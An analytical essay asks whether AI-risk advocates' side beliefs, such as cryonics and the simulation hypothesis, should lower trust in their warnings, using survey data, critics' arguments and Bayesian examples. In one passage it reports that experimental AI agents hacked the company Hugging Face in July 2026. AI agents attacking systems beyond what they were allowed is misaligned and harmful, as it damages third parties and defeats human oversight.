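# Inferring a thinker's unreliability from unusual side beliefs such as cryonics or simulation theory

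## Cryonics, simulation theory and the people who warn about AI

Several of the people who did most to spread the worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe also hold unusual beliefs about other things. Some advocate cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Some think there is a fair chance that the universe is a computer simulation. Critics argue that such beliefs reflect badly on their holders' judgement, and that the public should therefore trust their warnings about AI less. The target claim is the claim whose credibility is at stake, here that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A side belief is a belief the same person holds on a different matter.

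### Cryonics and the simulation hypothesis

Cryonics begins soon after legal death. The Berlin company Tomorrow Biostasis, which Fortune (2024) profiled, promises to send a specially equipped ambulance and a medical team, who cool the body with ice and water. They then infuse it with a cryoprotectant, a chemical that limits tissue damage from ice crystals, and take it to a facility in Switzerland, where it stays in a pod surrounded by liquid nitrogen at around minus 200 degrees Celsius. Some clients of other providers choose to have only their heads preserved, because they believe the brain holds whatever makes them who they are.

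Nobody has ever been revived after cryonic preservation, and advocates do not claim that it is possible today. They are betting that later technology will allow it and that the organisation holding the body will last until then. Most scientists are sceptical of cryonics, and some critics call it quackery. Even Yudkowsky, who founded the forum described below and has long urged people to sign up, grants in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* that cryonics is not a "slam-dunk", because the case for it involves guesses about society and questions of value as well as physics.

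The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and our world are a simulation running on the computers of a more advanced civilisation. Its modern form owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, nearly all of those that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument does not settle which, so a person can accept it and still think it unlikely that we live in a simulation. Talk of "believing in simulation theory" often blurs this distinction. Bostrom also wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to bring the danger from AI to general readers.

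### Rationalists, effective altruists and what they claim about AI

The rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason and decide better. The EA Forum has a short history of the site. In November 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the economist Robin Hanson became the main authors of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and filled it with his essays from the blog, known as the Sequences. The forum declined after 2013, when its best-known writers turned to other projects, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017.

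Cryonics was part of the Less Wrong forum's outlook from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Hanson both publicly advocate it, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* gives this as the probable reason the forum's readers know so much about the subject. But 252 of the 1,766 people in that survey, or 14 per cent, listed this side of the forum's outlook among their major frustrations with the site.

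Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford, and its early members gave mostly to global health charities, such as those that distribute mosquito nets. Many later concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good, and AI became one of their main concerns. The movement partly overlaps with the LessWrong community. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 26 per cent of respondents called themselves members of the effective altruist community, another 31 per cent chose "sorta", and 43 per cent said no.

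Both groups say that AI systems may soon outdo people at most intellectual work, that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems pursue aims people would endorse, and that a very capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control. Opinions differ widely on how great the danger is. Some say only that the risk is serious and deserves more research and regulation than it gets. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped start the effective altruist movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. By "existential" he means a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky is at the most pessimistic end. He and Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to apply literally to any superhuman AI that developers make with something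 like present techniques.

Ordinary members of the forum also disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated the probability that a global catastrophe from any cause would kill at least nine-tenths of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30 per cent, but a quarter said 10 per cent or less and another quarter said 65 per cent or more. A critic who wants to discredit the warnings should therefore specify which warning they mean. The claim that the risk deserves attention is much weaker than the claim that extinction is nearly certain, and accepting it requires much less trust in the speaker.

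### How common the side beliefs are

LessWrong has surveyed its readers since 2009, with gaps. The latest results, published in March 2025, are from the 2024 survey. The organiser, who writes as Screwtape, opened another survey in December 2025, but LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, listed no results from it by June 2026. These are the main figures from the two most recent surveys with results.

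| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 558 | 279 |
| Signed up for cryonics, or finishing the paperwork | 4.6% (24 people) | 5.0% (13 people) |
| Would like to sign up, but have not or cannot | 29.1% | 25.2% |
| Do not want to sign up | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| Probability that cryonics works, median (mean) | 10% (22.8%) | 10% (21.7%) |
| Probability that we live in a simulation, median (mean) | 10% (23.4%) | 15% (25.8%) |
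| Probability of the supernatural, median (mean) | 0.5% (8.6%) | 0.1% (11.6%) |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024 a quarter of respondents put the simulation hypothesis at 40 per cent or more and a quarter at 2 per cent or less, and the median respondent thought it much more likely false than true. The claim that "rationalists believe we live in a simulation" is true only of people at the top of that range. Joke answers do not explain the high figures. Screwtape includes an absurd question each year to catch them, and in 2024 only four people gave more than a 1 per cent chance that the Earth is flat.

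The LessWrong survey asks respondents to estimate the chance that an average person frozen today will return to life at some future time, assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, which reports the 2014 results, reproduces the wording. In 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent to this question and 30 per cent to the one about catastrophe. Someone who gave both answers would put the unconditional chance of revival at about 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 per cent. This is a rough figure because the two questions define catastrophe differently and the second stops at 2100.

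Most respondents expect cryonics to fail, and the people who pay for it are not much more hopeful. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of its chance of success was 17.5 per cent among those who had signed up, 30 per cent among those who wanted to but had not yet done so, and 5 per cent among those with no interest. In the 2012 survey, a sixth of the forum's veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics the lower probability of success, an odd pattern that *LessWrong and cryonics* tries to explain. Many of these people seem to sign up because they think a small chance of a very large benefit is worth the money, rather than because they are confident of success. That judgement is open to question, but it is separate from whether they think the procedure works.

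Hanson (2024), in *Cryonics Chances*, puts the number of people worldwide who have signed up for cryonics at about 4,000. That is roughly one person in two million, compared with one in twenty of the survey's respondents. The providers' figures are of the same order. Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, had 1,397 members at the end of 2021, counting only people who had completed all the legal and financial arrangements. It also had 189 "patients", its word for the dead people it keeps in storage. An undated notice in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* reports that Alcor later passed 1,500 members. A higher total of 1,927, in doc.surf's *Alcor Life Extension Foundation*, includes 222 people who have died. Tomorrow Biostasis told Fortune that it had around 700 paying members. Alcor warns that membership counts from different organisations can mislead, so any total of these figures would be approximate.

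However, comparing LessWrong with all of humanity exaggerates the forum's own contribution. The typical customer of Tomorrow Biostasis is a healthy person aged 30 to 40 who works in technology, more often a man than a woman. The 2024 respondents had a mean age of 32, 92 per cent were male at birth, and well over half of those who gave a profession worked or studied in computing. It would be more useful to compare the forum with young male programmers who have never heard of it, but membership totals don't make that possible. People outside the rationalist community also like the idea of cryonics more than they act on it. Hanson reports that about 30 per cent of his followers, and about 10 per cent of his undergraduates, say that cryonics makes sense for them.

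The surveys are also self-selected, since people answer only if they see the announcement and care enough to fill in a long questionnaire. In 2024, 41 per cent of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27 per cent had written a post that reached the forum's front page, a share that Screwtape himself thought could not be typical of its users. Keen members probably sign up for cryonics more often than casual readers do, which would make 5 per cent an overestimate for the readership as a whole. The much larger 2016 survey found a lower rate, with 47 of 2,565 respondents (1.8 per cent) signed up, though some of the 2,565 may not have answered that question. The 5 per cent figure also rests on only 13 people, so its ordinary margin of error runs from about 3 to about 8 per cent, even before any allowance for who chose to respond.

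The surveys are also an imperfect test of the critics' argument because the respondents are readers of a forum, most of whom have never warned the public about anything. In 2024, 24 per cent counted themselves members of the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Still, an earlier survey found some connection between the side beliefs and the warnings. Respondents with closer ties to the community were more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it, and also more likely to name hostile or indifferent AI as the likeliest cause of a global catastrophe. A readers' survey cannot show how often the leading public voices on AI risk hold either side belief.

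### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the standard way of weighing evidence, can be used to decide how much any of this should affect trust. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 10 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one case for and nine against.

Suppose that a railway company cancels a certain evening train one day in ten. That figure is the prior, the probability a traveller gives to a cancellation before any news about today. A colleague at the station then sends a message to say that the train is not running. From experience the traveller knows that she sends such a message on 90 per cent of the days when the company has cancelled the train. She also sends one on 5 per cent of the days when it is running, because she sometimes misreads the board. The message is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times more probable if the train is cancelled than if it is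 not, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the probability of a cancellation rises from 10 per cent to 67 per cent.

A person's reliability here means this same ratio, how much more likely she is to assert a given kind of claim when it is true than when it is false. A careless colleague who sends false alarms on 30 per cent of ordinary days has a ratio of 3, so his message raises the odds only to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If he sent the message just as often whether or not the train was running, his ratio would be 1, and the traveller's estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

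Suppose the traveller learns that the first colleague gave someone the wrong platform yesterday. He might reasonably cut her ratio from 18 to 12, which makes the odds 12 to 9 and the probability 57 per cent. The right figure depends on how often people who get platforms wrong also get cancellations wrong.

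## The argument from odd beliefs to poor judgement

Critics of the AI warnings see people make what looks like a mistake on one subject and trust them less on another. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave an unusually full version of this argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016).

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski's talk is a reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He lists the assumptions he thinks Bostrom needs, including that minds far cleverer than ours are possible, that computers can still become much faster and that an AI would want to improve itself. He says many of the people who accept these assumptions are "freakishly smart", but he does not find this reassuring. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy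 theorists, and he sometimes pulled over, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. AI scenarios give him the same feeling. As a remedy, he cites the blogger Scott Alexander's "epistemic learned helplessness", which means declining to trust one's own judgement of persuasive arguments.

Cegłowski then asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. The householder questions them for an hour, finds no holes in their case and ends up completely convinced. Cegłowski calls this the inside view, which means weighing the arguments on their merits. The outside view ignores what the visitors say and considers their robes and beads, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison. Judging by all his experience, the householder is dealing with a cult. The visitors have a brilliant argument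 for ignoring that instinct, but it also belongs to the inside view.

The reasoning is sound for anyone who is that easy to persuade. If false stories convince a person about as often as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the visitors' robes may be the best evidence he has. But the example also depends on the claim being about a UFO. If the same people in the same robes warned that the local reservoir was contaminated, a sensible householder would have the water tested. He disbelieves the UFO story mostly because he gives UFO landings a low prior, and the prior for an AI catastrophe is part of what the two sides dispute.

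Cegłowski then gives eleven objections to Bostrom's argument before turning to how its believers look from the outside. He says that anyone who takes AI risk seriously also has to take on "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs". One is that a superintelligent AI could build molecular machines that end material scarcity, scan brains so that people could move into new bodies or virtual worlds, and even bring back the dead. Another is that humanity must colonise the galaxy or die out.

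Cegłowski adds the simulation hypothesis to the list of odd beliefs. In his example, a future historian simulates the Second World War to learn what would have happened if Hitler had taken Moscow. The simulated people are conscious, so the historian's ethics board won't let her switch them off, and eventually they build computers and run simulations of their own. Simulated worlds soon outnumber the real one, so if we simply count worlds, ours is probably simulated. Cegłowski thinks that believing this amounts to believing in magic, because nobody inside a simulation could know the rules of the world outside. His version of the argument is cruder than Bostrom's, which allows for the possibility that hardly any civilisation ever runs such simulations.

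Cegłowski counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. Medical machines could keep the body young. A computer could run a scan of someone's brain, including the brain of a head frozen through cryonics. An AI could rebuild the dead from records and other people's memories. And if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it might restore us from a backup. He takes this as a sign that AI appeals to religious impulses.

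Cegłowski's talk mixes two arguments about the strange beliefs. The first is that they follow from the belief in superintelligence, so if they are absurd, that belief is probably wrong. This objection would be just as strong if nobody believed in superintelligence. The second is that the strange beliefs show something about the believers, whom Cegłowski describes as people who follow long chains of abstract reasoning to preposterous conclusions and feel sure of them. Only the second argument concerns judgement, and the first weakens it, because beliefs that all follow from one premise are weaker evidence of generally poor judgement than beliefs their holders reached separately.

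### Orwell on the socialists

George Orwell made a similar complaint about socialism in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937). He wrote that it seemed to attract every kind of crank in England, including fruit-juice drinkers, nudists, sandal-wearers, pacifists and feminists. When two elderly men in shorts got on a bus in Letchworth, he wrote, the passenger beside him murmured "Socialists".

Orwell, a socialist himself, thought the cranks put off ordinary people who would otherwise have supported socialism, but he did not think they made it any less true. He wrote that rejecting socialism because of the socialists was as absurd as refusing to travel by train because you dislike the ticket collector's face. His list also shows how opinions about crankery change, since it includes feminism, which few readers would now take as a sign of bad judgement. Anyone who did so in 1937 was marking some people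 down for a belief that later became common.

### The argument in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public concern about AI rose sharply. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Duncan (2026) reports in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. AI researchers' fears became front-page news, and several commentators looked into where they came from.

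Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had already tried to explain in a New York Times column why the heads of AI companies talk so readily about the dangers of their own products. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reprinted the column on 9 September. Newport thinks these executives are more eccentric than the public realises, though some people call the warnings marketing. He traces their ideas from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whom Yudkowsky discovered as a teenager in the 1990s, through the rationalists to the companies. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Newport therefore argues that when Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks gravely about AI, he need not have seen alarming new evidence,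 because rationalists have always talked that way.

This is a good argument, and it works even if every rationalist belief is true. If Amodei would have expressed the same fear whether or not his staff had found anything frightening, the public can learn very little from his statement about what they found. But the same test applies to people who are calm. Newport praises the moderation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has few links to rationalism. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to discourage alarm. Newport's argument also does not weaken any evidence that outsiders can examine, such as the report that METR, an organisation that investigates AI incidents, wrote about the July attack.

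In a later post, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that the Anthropic employees who speak of extinction and carry on regardless are "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to act reasonably. He is worried about their behaviour, because he thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He gives the July attack as an example. His doubt that they can build superintelligence is based on a separate technical argument, not on their weirdness. He argues that nobody knows how to do it and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough.

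Josh Marshall, who founded the political site Talking Points Memo, is in the same position as most readers. He says he lacks the knowledge to judge the dangers of AI and can only look for informed people who argue in good faith. He finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) absurd, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people predicting doom belong to those circles. But he adds that one can't conclude from this that "AI is fine". In a follow-up for Talking Points Memo, he says the same people are everywhere among those building AI as well as those warning about it. If belonging to those circles is a reason to distrust the warnings, it is also a reason to distrust the developers' assurances.

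Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, wants to keep people with such beliefs out of power. She imagines a government that puts drone safety in the hands of bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while the aviation engineers lose their jobs. Her harshest complaints are that AI safety researchers share houses and parties with the people they are supposed to check, and that they have drawn attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Both complaints would be just as serious if the researchers' opinions were conventional.

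### The premises

None of these writers sets out the steps from odd beliefs to distrust of the AI warnings. In order, they are roughly these:

1. The people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe hold odd beliefs about other things.
2. Those beliefs are mistakes.
3. People who make mistakes of this kind are more likely than others to make mistakes elsewhere.
4. Several odd beliefs are stronger evidence than one, and the weakness they reveal extends to judgements about AI.
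5. The case for worrying about AI depends on these people's judgement.

If all five are true, the case for worry is weaker than it looked before the odd beliefs came to light.

The first premise has to be true of the particular people giving the warnings, and "hold" has to be defined. The typical respondent to the 2024 LessWrong survey takes cryonics and the simulation hypothesis seriously but thinks each is probably false. The second premise applies only to beliefs that can be right or wrong. Singal's list of what puts people off the rationalists consists mostly of ways of living, such as polyamory and sex parties. A reader may dislike these, or the robes, but they are not mistakes of fact.

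The third premise is the hardest to establish by argument alone, since it is a claim about how errors go together in real people. Critics usually support it by pointing to a shared bad habit. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI, like parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, start with a few assumptions and then add dubious ones in a long chain of abstract reasoning. If they came to believe in cryonics the same way, an error there would be some evidence about their reliability on AI. The kind of error also matters, because a person who is slow to notice danger makes mistakes, but her warnings may deserve extra weight.

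The fourth premise makes two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that several odd beliefs are stronger evidence of poor judgement than one, but five that share a source may be little more revealing than a single belief. The second is that poor judgement on one subject carries over to others, but a person could judge the prospects for reviving frozen bodies very badly and still know a good deal about how companies train AI systems.

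Whether the fifth premise holds depends on who is listening. Marshall has to rely on other people for most of what he believes about AI, so their reliability matters a great deal to him. An engineer who has read the arguments and the experimental results can check much of the case herself, though she may still have to trust some things, such as an experienced researcher's sense of how hard it will be to control systems that nobody has built yet.

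### Three conclusions

Critics draw at least three conclusions from these premises: that people should give the advocates' word less weight, that the target claim is false, and that the claim does not deserve anyone's time. The premises support some of these conclusions much better than others.

If the premises are true, they support giving less weight to the advocates' word. In the railway example, a traveller who decided that his colleague's messages were worthless would go back to his initial 10 per cent. Likewise, a person who came to fear AI entirely because of Yudkowsky, then lost all confidence in him, should return to what they thought before hearing of him.

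The premises do not show that the claim is false. The colleague's message would be evidence that the train is running only if she sent it more often on days when the train runs than on days when it does not, and carelessness alone would not have that effect. A critic who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely needs some other reason, such as a low prior or Newport's technical argument. For the same reason, Marshall is right that we cannot conclude that AI is fine.

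Whether the claim is worth investigating also depends, among other things, on how much work it takes to check and how bad it would be to miss a real danger. The householder who doubts that the reservoir is contaminated may still pay for a water test. Newport's and Greenwood's conclusions about who should run or regulate AI companies also need the premise that people with odd beliefs act badly. Being right or wrong about the danger of AI doesn't determine how well someone would run a laboratory.

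### Arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of what they have said. It is a fallacy when used to refute reasoning that the audience can examine, but not when the audience is relying on the person's word, which is why lawyers may question a witness's eyesight. An advocate's odd beliefs can therefore be a fair reason to doubt their say-so but not to reject their published reasoning. People who are arguing rarely agree about which of the two is under attack. In October 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of personal attacks in an open letter on his blog. Pinker had already denied making any and had listed his arguments against the fear of superintelligence, which Alexander goes on to answer in the letter.

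Newport uses his history of the Extropians to suggest that AI executives would talk about catastrophe whatever the evidence. The origin of such a habit is relevant to that claim. He would commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from, if he used the history to show that superintelligence is impossible.

Guilt by association holds one person responsible for what other people believe. Marshall mentions a newspaper profile that placed Coxon's formative years in London's rationalist subculture. That may be a reason to ask what Coxon believes about cryonics or simulations, but it does not show what Coxon believes. Members of a group can resemble each other, so association is sometimes weak evidence, but it counts for much less once the person's own opinions are available. The subtitle of Duncan's essay contains different charges against the community, of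 abusive experiments, race science and a liking for autocracy. Those are mostly accusations about conduct and politics, and the reader can weigh them without knowing how likely cryonics is to work.

To accuse people of self-interest is to say that they would make the same claim whether or not it was true, because they gain by it. This fits badly with the argument from odd beliefs, because eccentricity can explain what people say only if they are sincere. An executive who exaggerates the danger to impress investors may not believe in it at all. Cegłowski makes both arguments, adding to his comparison with religion that the believers need money.

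### The reply from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found and which by then studied the dangers of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski point by point in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that people should trust an idea less if it looks crankish at first sight, but adds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once a listener has understood the reasoning, the speaker's appearance is little further evidence of whether the idea is right. MIRI also says that the surface evidence looks rather good, and names established researchers who take the dangers seriously, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto.

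Cegłowski claims that people who fear AI have to accept a whole basket of other beliefs. MIRI replies that beliefs often cluster because similar principles lie behind them, but that they remain separate beliefs. A person can care about making AI safe and think that molecular machines are impossible or that colonising the galaxy is a waste. The reply's writer personally finds the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable". This answers Cegłowski's claim, but not the argument about judgement, which requires only that many people who fear AI do accept the basket.

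MIRI mainly objects that outside-view arguments work equally well against true and false ideas. A clown who says that two and two make four is as easy to mock as one who says they make five, but the objection that his sum implies that zero equals one works only against the second. MIRI then imagines that Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat many people credit with saving up to a billion lives, had predicted that number in advance. The outside view would have rejected his prediction, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said such a thing.

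The examples of the clown and Borlaug both make the inside view look easier than it is. Anyone can check a sum, and Borlaug could have shown doubters his wheat. Cegłowski worried about cases in which the listener cannot tell a good argument from a bad one made brilliantly, and MIRI's advice to engage with the arguments does not help such a listener. Clowns would also deserve some suspicion if they got more sums wrong than other people.

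### When the outside view ends the discussion

Yudkowsky complained about this use of the outside view several years before Cegłowski's talk, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He agrees that it works for some questions. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they had with earlier essays. They could have made better predictions by ignoring their plans and looking at their past record. Yudkowsky thinks this works because the record contains many cases that resemble both each other and the new one.

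Nobody has a record like that for advanced AI, so people choose their own comparisons. One LessWrong contributor grouped the arrival of superintelligent AI with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Hanson compared it to the earlier jumps in growth that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted a new era in which the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play "reference class tennis", as he called it, he would choose the origin of life. Cegłowski's own talk opens with a comparison that suits the other side. In 1945, physicists wondered whether the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire, a strange fear that he calls legitimate and that they settled by calculation.

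Yudkowsky objected most to people using the outside view to declare a discussion over and to hint that anyone who kept arguing was showing off. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the conversation. He said that some kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that it is fair to treat them warily and to say so. Yudkowsky did not object to that, but he still thought Hanson's original post had gone further than that.

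Cegłowski spends a large part of his talk answering Bostrom's argument on its merits, but he also says he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against it, and he ends by telling them not to let the geniuses who run their industry talk them into anything. Someone who followed that advice would reject sound arguments for strange conclusions along with unsound ones. That is reasonable if sound ones are rare and missing one does little harm.

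## How far an odd belief should lower trust

Anyone who trusts a thinker less for believing in cryonics has to decide how much less. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, given a few probabilities. Nobody has measured these probabilities for the people who warn about AI, but a hypothetical example can show which ones matter most.

### A worked example

Suppose that a writer called Ruth warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that her listener cannot judge her reasons. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are only two kinds of thinker. Reliable thinkers give a warning like this 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 2 per cent of the time if it is false. Unreliable thinkers give it 10 per cent of the time whether or not it is true. The listener's trust in Ruth is the probability he gives to her being reliable, which starts at 50 per cent. Before hearing the warning, he thinks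 it has a 2 per cent chance of being true.

Suppose a reader is 50 per cent confident that Ruth is a reliable thinker, then learns that she expects doctors to revive the frozen dead one day. Suppose also that 5 per cent of reliable thinkers and 20 per cent of unreliable ones believe this. The belief is four times as common among the unreliable, so the odds that Ruth is reliable fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and the reader's trust in her falls to 20 per cent.

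At that level of trust, the chance that she gives the warning is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.084 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.084, or about 2.4, which raises the odds from 2:98 to about 4.8:98, a probability of 4.6 per cent.

If the listener had never heard about the cryonics, the two chances would have been 0.35 and 0.06, giving a ratio of 5.8 and a final probability of 10.6 per cent. The side belief therefore removes about 70 per cent of what the warning would have added. Complete trust in Ruth would have raised his probability to 38 per cent, and no trust would have left it at the original 2 per cent.

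The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| What changes | Trust after the side belief | Probability of the claim without the side belief | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| 10% of reliable thinkers hold the side belief | 33% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| 1% of reliable thinkers hold the side belief | 5% | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Trust starts at 90% | 69% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
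| Trust starts at 10% | 3% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| The claim has a prior of 20% | 20% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Unreliable thinkers give the warning 1% of the time | 20% | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| Unreliable thinkers give the warning 40% of the time | 20% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Reliable thinkers give a false warning 0.5% of the time | 20% | 12.0% | 4.8% |

How much a side belief should lower trust depends only on how many times more common it is among unreliable thinkers than among reliable ones. A belief held by 4 per cent of unreliable thinkers and 1 per cent of reliable ones should lower trust exactly as much as one held by 20 and 5 per cent. Showing that a belief is rare, or very probably false, is therefore not enough to show that it should lower trust in its holder. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) gives the example of a fair lottery. A witness who reports which ticket won reports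 something very improbable but loses no credibility, because a careless witness would have been no more likely to name that ticket.

The rate at which unreliable people give the warning matters about as much as the listener's first impression of Ruth. In the original figures, most of the false alarms come from unreliable thinkers. If such people seldom think of an AI catastrophe, the warning is considerable evidence even from someone with doubtful beliefs, but it is very weak evidence if everyone in Ruth's circle repeats it. Newport's argument about AI executives amounts to saying that this rate is high.

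The listener's prior strongly affects their final belief, but learning of Ruth's belief in cryonics divides the final odds on her warning by about 2.5 at any prior. Two people can therefore agree about what cryonics shows and still disagree about AI, because one began at 2 per cent and the other at 20. Differences in initial trust also push people apart. If two listeners both give her claim 2 per cent before she speaks, but one has 90 per cent trust in Ruth and the other has 10 per cent, they end up at 28.6 and 3.2 per cent. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that the same evidence can drive people apart in this way even if their opinion of the claim does not affect how they treat the evidence.

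The numbers are invented, so they don't show that 4.6 per cent is the right figure for anyone. But people who have to decide what to do about a danger usually work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

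### Learning about a source from what she says

Ruth's warning is itself evidence that she is unreliable. If her claim has a prior probability of 2 per cent, reliable thinkers give such a warning only about 3 per cent of the time overall, and unreliable ones 10 per cent of the time. Hearing it should therefore lower the listener's trust in her from 50 to 24 per cent, and then learning of her belief in cryonics should lower it to 7. The probability of her claim still rises, because the warning is evidence for the claim as well as against her reliability.

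*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares philosophers' models of how a listener should revise trust in a source after hearing what it reports. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin to decide what to report. If a listener thinks a claim has a 2 per cent chance of being true and its source a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, hearing the source assert the claim should raise the first figure to 5.8 per cent and lower the second to about 4 per cent. Erik Olsson's model instead allows a range of sources, from always right to always wrong, and the listener spreads his probability across that range.

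A listener can easily count the same warning twice. He might lower his trust in Ruth to 24 per cent because her warning is so alarming, then use that lower figure to decide how much weight to give the warning, and arrive at 5.3 per cent instead of 10.6. Critics make the same mistake without numbers when they argue that someone must be a crank because she fears AI, and that her fear can be ignored because she is a crank. The correct calculation uses the listener's trust before the warning, adjusted for everything else he knows about Ruth.

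The order in which he learns things should not affect the result either. If he hears the warning first, he reaches 10.6 per cent, and when he learns about the cryonics a year later he has to redo the calculation, which gives 4.6 per cent. If he lowers only his opinion of Ruth and leaves his opinion of AI unchanged, he will be more worried than someone who learned the same two facts in the opposite order. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see such order effects as rational, though they doubt that real people could remember every past report and recalculate each time.

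Simulations by Merdes and colleagues also show a limit to judging sources by what they say. In each run, an artificial agent heard ten reports about one claim from the same source, starting with trust of about two-thirds. One kind of agent adjusted its trust according to how well each report fitted its current opinion, and another kept its trust fixed. Their final beliefs were about equally accurate. Neither could tell that a source was consistently wrong, because consistent falsehoods look the same as consistent truths to an agent that begins by trusting the source. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with checking a source's past statements against what actually happened, which gives a firmer estimate of reliability where such a record exists.

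The simulations concerned repeated reports on a single question, so they do not show how well a belief about cryonics predicts judgement on AI. But a listener who trusts Ruth less because her belief sounds wrong to him is using the weaker method, since he has not seen her prediction fail. If he is wrong about cryonics, he has lowered his trust in her for a belief she got right.

People do seem to trust a source at least a little less after it makes an implausible claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 416 online workers to read short stories and rate a claim from 0 to 10. In one story, a clinical nurse specialist recommends Valium for a severe cough and later says that a new medicine prevents heart attacks and strokes. Readers who first saw an implausible claim like the one about Valium rated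 the second claim 0.64 points lower than readers who first saw a plausible one. A third group, which saw only the second claim, rated it 0.56 points higher than the readers who first saw an implausible claim, but Collins and colleagues considered that comparison inconclusive.

An effect of about half a point is modest, and the two claims in each story were usually close in subject. The nurse spoke about medicine both times, and a sports reporter went from horses to yachts. Cryonics and AI are less closely related. In earlier experiments, Collins and colleagues asked directly how reliable the speaker seemed. An implausible claim lowered the rating by 1.1 points among volunteers mostly recruited through Lund University in Sweden. In a replication with online workers, the drop was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. The experiments also measure only how people adjust their trust,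 and a common adjustment may still be too large or too small.

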